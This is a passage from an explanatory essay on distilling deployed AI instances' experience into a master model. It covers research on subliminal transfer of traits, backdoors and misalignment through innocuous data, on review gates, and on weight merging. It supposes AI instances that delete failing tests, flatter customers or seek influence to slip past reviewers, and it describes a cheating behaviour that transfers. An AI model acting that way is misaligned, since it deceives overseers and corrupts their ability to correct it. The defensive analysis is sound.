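Some robot simulations gave the opposite result. *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024) compared two populations that differed only in whether offspring inherited what their parents had learned. The Lamarckian robots, which did inherit it, adapted faster when the ground changed from flat to rugged. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) suspected that results differed because the studies used different kinds of environmental change. They evolved populations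 of 100 soft-bodied virtual robots for 100 generations, repeated each experiment 20 times, and tried two learning methods.

On rugged ground, Lamarckian inheritance did better no matter how much the terrain changed between generations, presumably because a good way of walking over one rough surface also works on another. The researchers then made the robots travel left in one generation and right in the next. Darwinian robots did better in this test with both learning methods, because Lamarckian offspring inherited a habit of moving the wrong way. When the researchers added a single input indicating which way to go, Lamarckian inheritance did better again. Its combination with reinforcement learning, in which a robot adjusts its behavior in response to rewards, had produced the worst result and now produced the best. Inheriting what parents had learned was therefore a disadvantage only when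 the changes required conflicting behavior and the robots had no way to detect which behavior was needed.

The same may be true of lessons from AI instances. If one customer wants brief reports and another wants detailed ones, a master that learns only to be brief will write reports that are too short for the second. A lesson that includes the circumstances in which it applies could serve both. But a master could also inherit a bad habit that appears only in certain circumstances, and a test that doesn't include those circumstances would miss it.

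*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a case that suits Lamarckian inheritance, in which the environment changes once and learning always moves behavior in the right direction. At the start, one individual in 10,000 already has the best behavior for the new environment, and learning closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation. The population's loss of growth from unsuitable behavior fell to 1% of its initial level in about 145 generations with Darwinian inheritance, 22 with Lamarckian inheritance, and 6.2 when individuals also tried out a variant of their behavior each generation. But the Darwinian individuals do not learn, so the comparison exaggerates what inheritance would add for AI instances that can already learn on the job.

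Lo and Zhao also proved that if the evaluator guiding learning has the wrong target, behavior settles on that target. Progress by the evaluator's own measure is as fast as before, and testing more variants only gets behavior to the wrong target sooner. The population eventually recovers because a separate lineage has kept the right behavior and outgrows the misguided one. A small error can take a long time to correct. In the numerical example, individuals chose one of two actions 40% of the time before the change and should choose it 60% of the time afterward. If the evaluator's target were 55%, the correct lineage's growth advantage over the misguided one would be only about a sixteenth of its advantage over the old behavior. An operator that releases only one master has no competing lineage to correct such an error.

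### What a reviewer can do that natural selection cannot

These simulations had no review step before inheritance. In the 1997 experiments, the Lamarckian agents' offspring inherited the changed weights in full, and the consequences appeared only after the offspring began using them. A reviewer could have tested each new set of weights on all eight kinds of item and rejected any that could no longer make an old distinction. The results are therefore evidence against copying everything that instances learn, but they don't show how well a reviewed channel would work.

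If an update goes wrong, an operator can restore an earlier master, whereas natural selection cannot bring back a lineage that has died out. The operator can also test a candidate in situations that no instance has met yet, while natural selection acts only on what organisms encounter.

In other respects, natural selection has the advantage. It depends on whether organisms survive and reproduce, while a reviewer must rely on tests that may measure the wrong thing. A body's cells also cannot find out how the germline works and change their behavior to get into it, as an influence-seeking instance might to get through the gate.

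## How does distillation put an instance's experience into the master's weights?

Suppose an operator wants the master to learn what the airline's coding instance found out about time zones. The operator could train a copy of the master on the instance's transcripts, or train the copy to imitate the instance itself. The operator could also write the lesson down and train the copy to behave like a master that has the lesson in its prompt. These methods differ in what they transfer and in what they leave a reviewer to check.

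The simplest method is to train a copy of the master on the instance's transcripts. The copy learns to predict each word the instance wrote from the words before it. But a transcript of several hours' work is mostly false starts, and the copy learns to reproduce those as well as the fix at the end.

If the instance's weights have changed, an operator can train the copy to imitate the instance itself by giving the instance any prompts, including ones unrelated to airlines, and training the copy to answer the same way. This can transfer skills that nobody could put into words, but it can also transfer faults. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ErrOPD* with a deliberately trivial fault. They trained teacher models to score lists of eight items but stop after the seventh about a fifth of the time. The student models almost never made this mistake at first, but after training on text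 the teachers had written, they made it 19 to 23 percentage points more often, about as often as the teachers did.

In context distillation, the teacher is the current master with the lessons in its prompt, and the student is the same master without them. Both start with the same weights, so any difference in their behavior comes from the lessons. The student trains until it behaves roughly like the teacher without having the lessons in its prompt.

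### The objective and one training step

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, train the student to minimise this quantity:

L(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) Σₜ D_KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ], with (x, c) ∼ D and y ∼ π_θ(· | x)

Here θ stands for the student's weights, x for a task, c for the lessons, and D for the training set of tasks and lessons. The student's response is y, its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) is |y|, and y_<t is the part before position t. The student's probabilities for the next token are π_θ, and the teacher's are π_teacher. The dot stands for every token that could come next, and E for an average over tasks, lessons and responses. Only the teacher's probabilities are conditioned on c.

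D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At each position it equals

Σᵥ π_θ(v) × [log π_θ(v) − log π_teacher(v)]

where v runs over the possible tokens. It is zero if student and teacher agree exactly and positive otherwise. To save computation, Ye and colleagues include only the 256 tokens that the student considers most likely.

A training step begins with a task, such as finding out why an airline's tests fail every night, and a lesson, such as "if tests fail only at night, compare the time zones of the tests and the server". The student receives only the task and starts to write a diagnosis. Suppose that at one position it gives a 5% probability to blaming the time zone and 95% to blaming a slow database. The teacher receives the lesson, the task and the student's words so far, and gives these options 80% and 20%. The divergence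 at this position is 0.05 × log(0.05/0.8) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.2), or about 1.34. The training program repeats this calculation at every position, averages the results, and adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the average. The student is now a little more likely to blame the time zone. The teacher's weights stay the same, and the next step begins with new tasks. Ye and colleagues used 50 steps with 128 tasks in each.

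The method is called on-policy because the student trains on its own responses, so it gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to. In older versions of context distillation, the teacher writes the responses and the student learns to reproduce them. On Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, a small model succeeded 6.3% of the time without lessons and 20.2% with lessons in its prompt. After on-policy distillation, it succeeded 26.5% of the time without lessons in its prompt, compared with 22.9% after the older method. These last two results varied too much between runs to show a clear difference. Ye and colleagues also kept whichever saved version did best on the test, which somewhat inflates such scores.

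Keeping the teacher fixed mattered more. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target, the student reached 53.9% with a fixed teacher but only 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's. A fixed teacher suits a reviewed channel because it can be the master that reviewers have already approved.

### Online Experiential Learning

Largely the same Microsoft researchers then built a full cycle from use to new weights. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), small models played Frozen Lake on a three-by-three grid with two holes, and Sokoban on a six-by-six grid with one box. The researchers left the rules out of the instructions, so the models had to work them out. After each move, the models received a description of what had happened and the new map. They received no scores or human ratings.

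The cycle starts with collecting transcripts of these games. The model then reads the transcripts one at a time and adds general rules or strategies to a list. In most of the experiments, it wrote one or two short items for each of 25 or 50 transcripts. The researchers repeated this ten times with different random choices, producing ten lists.

To put the lists into the weights, the researchers took a second batch of games and cut each one off just before one of the model's moves. The student writes the next move, and its probabilities are compared with those of a fixed teacher that has one of the lists in its prompt. This stage doesn't require running the game again, which would also help an AI company, since it usually cannot rerun a customer's systems just to train a model. The updated model then plays new games, and the cycle repeats.

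Written lessons worked much better than raw transcripts. On Sokoban, the model solved 7.5% of puzzles without any experience. With raw transcripts in the prompt it solved 10.9%, but after distillation it solved only 7.8%. With lessons in the prompt it solved 18.2%, and after distillation 21.4%. The student can do better than its teacher because it also trains on game positions that weren't used to write the lessons. Success rates on new maps rose further over later rounds, and by the third round the Frozen Lake model's responses were about 30% shorter. These games are very small, so the results are better evidence that the cycle works than of how much it would add to a job such as software maintenance.

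The model also learned more from its own experience than from a larger model's. On Frozen Lake, a small model reached 31.1% after distilling lessons from its own games, but 22.7% with lessons from a model more than twice its size. An operator might lose some performance by having a separate, more trusted model write the lessons, but this experiment can't isolate that effect because the larger model also played the games.

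Dong and colleagues did not select or check the lessons before training, and some of the Sokoban examples they print are wrong. According to these examples, the player should head straight for the square marked O and treat X as an obstacle, but X is the box that the player has to push onto O. Anyone who knew the rules would notice the mistake at once, but a gate based only on success rates might let it through, because the model's success rate in Sokoban rose. Ye and colleagues print a less harmful example from Frozen Lake, in which the holes are called walls but the advice to avoid them is still correct.

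### What survived on 749 software tasks

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, Experience Distillation, on work much closer to the airline example. The agent received a software project and a description of a problem, and had to repair the code. It could try up to ten times, with its earlier attempts still in its context. The researchers kept only records in which the agent failed at least once before producing an accepted repair. The records averaged about 60 turns and 82,000 tokens.

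They then gave the model a shortened version of its record and used this model as the teacher. At each point in the original attempts, the teacher wrote what it would do next, knowing how things had turned out. The student saw the work up to that point, without the record, and learned to write the same decision. The method replaces the agent's original choices with better-informed ones, again without running the software.

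| Method | Tasks solved on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the records | 8.0% |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% |
| Experience kept in the prompt | 76.4% |

The last figure is a practical upper limit, since it shows how well the model does when it can consult the experience directly. Experience raised the success rate by 71.1 points in the prompt and by 46.1 points after distillation, so distillation kept about 65% of the gain. Ordinary fine-tuning kept less than 4%. Gou and colleagues also trained the model with reinforcement learning, which needed about 505 attempts per task to reach 17.7%. Experience Distillation used less than a ninth as many attempts.

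Much of the missing 35% seems to be a loss of reliability, because the distilled model could usually still find a repair with more attempts. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 80.9% of tasks at least once, compared with 86.4% for the model with experience in its prompt and 31.9% for the original. By this measure, distillation preserved about 90% of the gain.

However, the test uses the same 749 tasks that produced the experience, and each record ends with an accepted repair of the problem being tested. The 76.4% result in the main experiment therefore measures how well the weights retain solutions. It provides little evidence about whether the model has become a better programmer.

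Gou and colleagues also tested distillation on 494 new tasks, where it raised success from 4.6% to 8.8%. The rate nearly doubled, but the gain of 4.2 points is less than a tenth of the gain on the old tasks. The gain was about as large in unfamiliar projects as in projects the model had worked on before, which suggests that the model learned some generally useful habits and that knowing a particular project helped little with new problems in it. The result on new tasks is more relevant to a master that serves many customers, but it is less complete, because there is no figure for how much the old experience would have helped with new tasks if it had stayed in the prompt.

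A teacher that has seen how every attempt turned out can evidently still recommend an idea that failed. In one case from Gou and colleagues, users of MapStore2, a web application for exploring maps, could not remove a filter by clicking its x. The agent's first five repairs failed and the sixth worked. Gou and colleagues print four of the decisions the teacher wrote with this record available. Two match the successful repair, and the other two repeat ideas from failed attempts. The distilled model still repaired the fault in all ten of its attempts, while the original model never did.

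### Unfamiliar skills and unfamiliar errors

The on-policy method that worked well for Ye and Dong did little for Gou and colleagues, who tried it on two text adventure games. It kept 9.1% and 0.4% of the gain from experience, compared with 96.7% and 98.4% for their usual method. They suspect that a student without the record rarely makes the good moves on its own, so the teacher can seldom reinforce them.

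Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. The objective of Ye and colleagues uses reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's probability. Forward KL weights it by the teacher's. Suppose a student takes some action with probability p and its teacher takes it with probability q, and let η be the learning rate. The log-odds of the action, log(p/(1 − p)), then change at these rates:

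- under reverse KL, 2ηp(1 − p) × (log-odds of q − log-odds of p)
- under forward KL, 2η(q − p)

When the student's probability p of taking an action is tiny, the factor p makes the reverse KL rate tiny. If the teacher takes the action 20% of the time and the student 0.07%, the formula gives forward KL a rate about 50 times as high. Li and colleagues found that the formula correctly predicts which method transfers a rare action, but not how fast.

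Their experiments with shortened lists fit this. Within 42 training steps, forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes a similar result for a harmless habit. The teacher's prompt contained a correct example and an instruction to speak only Spanish. Students in most set-ups learned to respond in Spanish too, but those trained on their own responses with reverse KL did not.

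The factor p applies to any action the student rarely takes, whether good or bad. A broad hint about avoiding holes probably favors moves the student already makes sometimes, but a repair found after five failures may be one it would almost never try. An operator who relied on reverse KL to keep out new faults could therefore also keep out the most valuable discoveries.

It also does little against faults the master already has. In one pair of models, a student that made the list error in only 0.11% of its outputs adopted it from the teacher within the same 42 steps. The master in the earlier example already deletes tests in 2% of difficult repairs, so a teacher that deletes them more often could probably raise that rate. With five times as much training, even students that had never made the list error adopted it in three of eight runs. A channel that updates the master every week would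 keep adding such training.

### Where a reviewer can step in

Context distillation lets a reviewer remove bad lessons, such as deleting failing tests, from the list before any weights change. The list is also far shorter than the material it came from. Dong and colleagues limited each list to 8,192 tokens, about a tenth the length of an average record in the software experiment.

The reviewer can also try out the lessons before training. Adding the list to the approved master's prompt creates the teacher, so the operator can run its usual safety tests on the teacher and see roughly how the candidate will behave. If the teacher starts deleting tests, the reviewer can remove lessons one at a time until it stops, which takes much less compute than training a new candidate for each guess. But the distilled student will differ somewhat from its teacher, as its better Sokoban score shows, so it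 still needs tests of its own.

Ye and colleagues ran a simple check of this sort in some experiments. They collected 300 lists, tried each on new problems, and trained only on the one that scored highest. On Frozen Lake, this raised the distilled model's success rate from 26.5% to 38.3%. As a gate, however, the check tests only ability, and choosing the top scorer adds another round of selection.

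Striking out a bad lesson doesn't remove every trace of it. In Online Experiential Learning, the student also trains on unfinished transcripts. If an instance has already deleted some tests in one of them, both student and teacher will continue from there, so a reviewer needs to check the transcripts as well. Experience Distillation is harder to review because its teacher works from shortened records of whole attempts instead of a few general lessons. Its best result on the software tasks used about 172 million tokens of teacher-written decisions, far more than people could read, so an operator would have to rely on samples or automatic filters.

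A reviewer can do much less when the teacher is a changed instance, because it has no list of lessons to edit. The operator can ask it only about software and inspect its answers, but answers that look harmless can sometimes transfer a hidden trait. When the teacher is the approved master, its weights contain nothing new, so any new behavior comes from text that someone could have read, though they may misjudge how that text will affect the model.

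Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, describe a system that leaves no opportunity for review. It collects live conversations, trains a small set of added weights on them, and loads these straight into the model serving users. The researchers tested it on a model that had to keep following complicated rules while another model tried to make it break them. The success rate rose from 27.2% to 75.2%, while putting earlier examples in the prompt gave 24.1%. An operator could add a review by holding back each new set of weights, but would lose the continuous updating that the system is designed for.

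### Keeping the lessons outside the weights

An operator might prefer to keep lessons as text if that form is easiest to review. *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) compared this with training lessons into a student's weights, using a simulated robot arm that had to reach a cube. The teacher could look up written lessons and pictures from its own past attempts. Training a student on the teacher's behavior, including the gist of the lessons, raised its success rate by only one percentage point over training on the actions alone. Giving a trained student access to the stored lessons, without changing its weights, raised its success rate by 34 points.

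Tu suggests that the student learned from training a correction that helps on average, and that the stored lessons let it choose the correction that suited each situation. Tu notes that the test, which used one round of training and a small set of added weights, was too weak to rule out a useful effect from training. On a harder task, access to the lessons added only six points, which could have been chance.

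Storing lessons as text also has limits. Dong and colleagues found that the benefit of adding lessons levelled off as the lessons filled the model's context, and software that shortens old notes to save space can lose what was in them. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that repeatedly compressing the context preserved 36.8% of a model's knowledge after three cycles, while training the knowledge into the weights preserved 80.4%. This doesn't contradict Tu's result, because a system that looks up the original notes doesn't need to compress them each time. An operator could keep situation-specific lessons, such as one laboratory's way of preparing slides, in a reviewed collection of notes, and distil only the lessons that help almost everywhere.

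A compromise is to distil each lesson into its own small set of added weights, as *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) proposes, and load that set only when it seems relevant. An operator could then withdraw one bad lesson without rolling back the others. But the added weights are no more readable than the master's, so the operator would still have to keep each lesson's original text for reviewers to check.

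## Can screening the training data keep unwanted traits out?

An operator could screen what instances have written before training a candidate on it. People or another model would read the transcripts and discard any in which an instance deletes tests, flatters a customer or tries to influence its successors. But this works only if an unwanted trait leaves some sign in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pass on traits through data unrelated to them.

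### A love of owls in lists of numbers

The researchers gave a model a prompt that made it love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. They then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without the owl prompt. When they asked this student about its favorite animal, it chose owls much more often than the original model did, and also more often than a control student trained on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt.

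Tests with other animals, trees and misalignment gave similar results. In one test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. A student trained on this reasoning still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through number sequences after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Traits could pass through computer code too.

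Cloud and colleagues tested whether other models could detect the traits in the data. The models could not do so reliably, either when asked to classify the data or when given examples to learn from. The researchers also read many examples themselves and saw no sign of the traits.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, extended the experiment to new kinds of data, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. They found some transfer in every task, but the amount varied widely. A student trained on news summaries from a whale-loving teacher named whales almost every time, while summaries from a giraffe-loving teacher had no effect.

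### Why unrelated data moves a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and its teacher started from the same weights, a single, sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs are about.

A simplified case with one numerical output shows why. Let Δ be the list of small changes in the teacher's weights since it was copied from the master. For a given input, let g be the list of how strongly each weight affects the output.

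1. The teacher's output differs from the master's by g · Δ, which is each weight's change times its effect, added up.
2. The student is still identical to the master, so its output differs from the teacher's by the same amount.
3. A training step that reduces the squared error changes the student's weights by η(g · Δ)g, where η is a small positive step size.
4. The product of this change with Δ, which measures movement toward the teacher, is η(g · Δ)². A square cannot be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher unless their outputs were already the same.

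Suppose the teacher's work raised one weight by 0.2 and another by 0.1. Both weights affect the answer to a number puzzle equally, so the teacher's answer differs from the master's by 0.3. When the student trains on that answer with a step size of 0.1, both of its weights rise by 0.03. If the first weight also makes the model more willing to delete tests, the student becomes slightly more willing to delete them, even though it trained only on numbers.

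A student that started with different weights would use them differently, so learning to reproduce the teacher's numbers might have no effect on how it treats tests. The theorem also covers only one small training step, while a real run takes hundreds or thousands. A student that moves closer to its teacher overall may still move away from it in some respects. In the example, the student raised both weights equally, although the teacher had changed one twice as much as the other. A behavior that depends on the difference between the two weights might therefore not transfer.

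Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits by imitating a teacher, even though its training included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

### Instances of one master share a starting point

The experiments with language models also suggest that the starting point matters. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preferences to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to a student based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the peer-reviewed account published in *Nature* in 2026, puts the condition slightly more broadly, saying that the two models need to have the same base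 or behaviourally matched bases.

A company that distils a large model into a separately trained small one therefore avoids most of this problem, but a reviewed channel doesn't, because the instance and the candidate both start as copies of the master. Using a single master prevents instances from passing on changes directly, but it also makes hidden transfer most effective.

An instance can pass on hidden traits even if its weights never change. The owl-loving teacher had ordinary weights and an unusual prompt, much like an instance that has learned only by keeping notes. If those notes give the instance an unwanted trait, training on its transcripts might pass on the trait even if it is never mentioned in them. A reviewer would need to read the notes as well as the transcripts.

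In these experiments, one biased teacher usually wrote all the training data. A channel would mix records from thousands of instances, so a single goal variant's influence would probably be much weaker. Shared drift is more worrying. If most instances have changed in the same way, most of the records could carry the same hidden signal.

### Hacking, triggers and skills

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complicated than a favorite animal, again using teachers and students with the same base model.

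| Trait | Training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in a chess game | 100,000 number sequences | nearly every game | 58.3% of games | 10.9% for the original model |
| Answering in French when the prompt contains a female name | 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% of such prompts | 23.5% | 0% for prompts with male names |
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6% for a student of the original model |

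The French habit is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a certain trigger is present. The student learned both the trigger and the response from numbers alone. A tester who never used a female name would have missed the habit.

In the chess and French experiments, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the token it chose. Training on the chosen tokens alone also transmitted the backdoor, but after 4.5 million sequences the student answered only 8.5% of female-name prompts in French. An operator could therefore weaken hidden transfer by keeping only the text that instances write. This is not a complete defence, because the student in the letter-counting experiment learned from ordinary text.

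Dubiński and colleagues say their results show that such transfer is possible but do not establish how much it matters in commercial training. The same hidden route can also transmit useful skills, so blocking it would lose some of those too.

### A dispute about training settings

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the rank limits how complex the effect of the added weights can be. They found the strongest transfer at middle ranks and none when they trained all the model's weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher did so in 50.4%. The student's rate fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard system prompt used in training.

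*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this pattern to the use of one learning rate for every rank. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the most. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with rank-1 added weights named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. But with 500,000 different sequences, training all the weights also produced strong transfer. Repeating a small set of sequences produced much less transfer than adding new ones. Feng and colleagues chose the settings that produced the most transfer, so their percentages are closer to a worst case than to what an operator should expect.

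Their results count against a gate that limits the size of each update. They added penalties that kept a student's weights close to their starting values, and this increased hidden transfer. They suggest that a constrained student cannot easily memorise thousands of sequences, so training produces a simpler change that fits them all, such as a general fondness for cats. An operator with millions of instances would also have far more varied data than these experiments used, so training all the weights might not prevent hidden transfer.

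The finding about prompts probably won't help much either. Instances and candidates are likely to run with the same standard prompt, and Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer when the prompts matched. The finding also means that reviewers who test a candidate with a different prompt could miss a trait that customers would see.

### One direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how numbers can transmit a love of cats. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations to change the model's behavior. The researchers found the teacher's vector by subtracting the teacher's average activations under a neutral prompt from its average activations under the prompt about loving cats. After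 they trained a student on numbers the teacher generated, the student's activations had shifted from the original model's in nearly the same direction as the teacher's vector.

They then tested whether this direction causes the transfer. Removing it from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the effect on the student, even though the teacher still had its prompt. Adding the direction to a model without the prompt produced numbers that transmitted the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference.

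On this account, adding the vector makes the teacher talk about cats but also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A filter can remove the talk about cats, but the altered numbers remain, and the easiest way for the student to reproduce them is to learn the vector. Another model would represent cats differently, so training it on the same numbers would not produce the same preference. The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For four of them, adding the vector did not change what the model preferred, and none of those four preferences transferred.

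A single vector doesn't explain everything students learn. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on letter counting and reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for their best student. When the correct count was higher than any in the training examples, accuracy was zero with the vector and 11.1% for the student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also reports that students imitate the vector of a steered teacher but not that of a prompted one, which is hard to reconcile with Blank's account.

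### Looking for the trait in the weights

If a trait corresponds to a direction, an operator could look for that direction instead of searching the text for the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that the weight changes that a steered teacher's data would produce correlate with the teacher's vector, which might provide a way to audit data before training. The operator of a reviewed channel could also compare the master with any instance whose weights it has saved, by running both on the same prompts and measuring how their activations differ. But useful lessons also change activations, so the operator would still have to work out what each difference means.

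Egan and colleagues developed a method for traits that nobody has identified. One teacher produces data for several different tasks, and the operator trains a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. The skills needed for each task vary, but the teacher's hidden trait should change every copy in much the same way. Let Δ̄ be the average of the resulting weight changes, and let S be their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary across datasets. The estimated direction of the trait is then

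û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

When the directions vary independently, the method amounts to dividing the average change in each direction by the variance of that change. Suppose three datasets change a model by 1.05, 0.9 and 1.05 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The skill has the larger average change, 6 compared with 1. But its variance is about 10.7, while the trait's is 0.005, so the trait scores 200 and the skill about 0.6.

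In tests with animal preferences, removing the estimated direction suppressed the preference with little loss of task performance. Pushing the model far in the direction opposite the original preference made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would help a reviewer who didn't know what to look for.

These experiments used one model with seven billion parameters, and the teacher had the same prompt for every task. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find. It could also mistake a generally useful lesson, such as checking a result before reporting it, for an unwanted trait. A habit of deleting tests only when a repair is hard could do serious damage without affecting most tasks, so Egan and colleagues seem too optimistic in arguing that a trait that transfers unevenly is less of a threat.

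### Screening by origin

Since harmless-looking data can carry a trait, the *Nature* paper suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data came from. An operator that records which instance wrote each transcript could discard everything from an instance that deleted tests, including its work on unrelated jobs. This takes little effort, but it also loses that instance's good lessons, and it only helps if someone has noticed the bad behavior.

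Choosing which records to train on can itself transmit a trait. Feng and colleagues studied a method that selects pairs of existing answers, one preferred and one rejected. A model scores each pair by how much a prompt about loving owls would move it toward the preferred answer. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire a preference for owls, even though the model prompted to love owls wrote none of the answers. The researchers designed this selection to transmit the preference, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary screening model would do the same by accident. Still, an operator that uses instances of the master to screen other instances' work can't rule out that the screeners will pass on their own traits through what they select.

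### Training a student with a different base

An operator could instead train a student that doesn't share the teacher's starting weights. In the letter-counting experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model from another family on the teacher's answers. That model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control, although it could learn the task well from direct examples. However, Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different bases. Preferences can also survive in ordinary prose after a filter removes every obvious reference to them, and some of these preferences affect students with other bases. Later investigators found that people and language models could often recognise the subtle traces that remained. A different base therefore seems to block most signals that nobody can read, and careful reading may catch some of the others.

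This approach requires a second model of similar ability, with its own training and safety tests. Changing the base model once would not be enough, because instances of the new master would share its starting weights. The operator could alternate between two separately trained families, using instances of each to teach the other. After many rounds of imitation, the two might become behaviourally matched, which could allow hidden transfer again. None of the experiments covered here tested this.

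### Distilling into a reset network

Another way to break the link is to erase some or all of the student's starting weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied this as a way to remove unwanted abilities. The researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, then used existing methods to suppress its Korean. A little further training on Korean brought the ability back, because much of it was still in the weights. When they distilled the suppressed model into a network with random weights, the new network kept the English but learned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model had relearned it.

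To save computation, they also tried a partial reset, in which the student starts with the weights

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

α sets how much of the old weights is erased, from none at 0 to all at 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. In Lee and colleagues' small-scale tests, more erasure made the removal more durable but required more training to recover the wanted abilities. The strongest version matched a model that had never seen the unwanted material, using 60–80% of the compute needed to train one from scratch. At that rate, weekly updates would use as much compute as 31 to 42 full training runs a year, so this would probably be practical only for occasional major versions. In a more realistic test on a model with two billion parameters, a partial reset also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average. The researchers think longer distillation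 would reduce this loss.

These experiments removed known abilities that the researchers had already suppressed in the teacher. They didn't test whether a reset stops a hidden trait. There is some reason to expect a full reset to do so, since the student no longer shares the teacher's starting weights. It might also remove a backdoor whose trigger never appears during distillation. But a student would still learn any unwanted behavior that the teacher openly displays, and a partly reset student keeps some of the shared weights. Adding noise alone is not a reliable filter either. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, adding noise to both teacher and student increased hidden transfer by a factor of 1.8 in one model and 2.7 in another.

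### Using the approved master as the teacher

The remedy that takes the fewest resources is context distillation, with the approved master as teacher and reviewed written lessons in its prompt. The link between teacher and student remains, but traits hidden in an instance's weights can't pass directly to the student.

The lessons can still pass on unwanted traits, because the teacher in the owl experiment was also an ordinary model with a prompt. A lesson that makes the teacher more eager to please could affect all its answers, and the student could learn that eagerness from tasks unrelated to customers. Reviewers would therefore need to test each lesson on the teacher first. A person could also rewrite the lessons to guard against hidden patterns in an instance's wording. Using another model would be cheaper, but Blank and colleagues found that a biased model can transmit its preference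 by paraphrasing, so the operator would need to trust the rewriter.

This remedy also limits what the master can learn. Dubiński and colleagues tried to improve letter counting with written instructions, but the best prompt raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 29.8%. Training on the skilled teacher's unrelated answers raised it to 44.1%. Some skills an instance learns may be similarly hard to put into words, and a channel that accepts only written lessons would lose them.

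## What survives when the weights of many instances are averaged?

Merging works directly on the instances' weights, so it may pass on skills that nobody can put into words. It needs little computing power, but it gives reviewers no lessons to edit or transcripts to screen. The merging method determines what reaches the candidate master. A plain average keeps what most instances have in common and weakens what only a few learned, whether that is a useful skill or an unwanted goal.

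### Task vectors

An instance's task vector is the list of differences between its weights and the master's:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ

Here θ stands for the master's weights and θᵢ for those of instance i. If a month of work raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.62, the entry for that weight is 0.12. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace the idea to Ilharco and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that adding the task vectors of several specialised models to their common ancestor can produce one model with all their skills. With N instances, the sum is

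candidate = θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_Nτ_N

where each λ sets how strongly one instance's changes count. If every λ is 1/N, the candidate is simply the average of the instances' weights.

An operator can also subtract a task vector, which developers have done to make models less toxic. For example, it could train a copy of the master to delete tests and then subtract that copy's vector from the candidate. Song and Zheng warn that unwanted behavior may be entangled with legitimate abilities. A copy that learns to delete tests probably also gets better at finding them, which is a skill programmers need.

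The operator has to compute each vector by subtracting the weights that the instance started from. If an instance started from the previous master but the operator subtracts the current master's weights, the result contains the entire last update with its sign reversed, so adding it would partly undo that update.

### Why a common start makes merging work

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random weights usually produces a useless network, because the units in a layer have no fixed order. Suppose the first unit in one network responds to dates and the second to place names, while the other network has them the other way round. Both networks work equally well, because their outgoing connections are swapped too. But in the averaged network, each unit responds partly to dates and partly to place names. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million equivalent orders,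 so two separately trained networks are very unlikely to match by chance.

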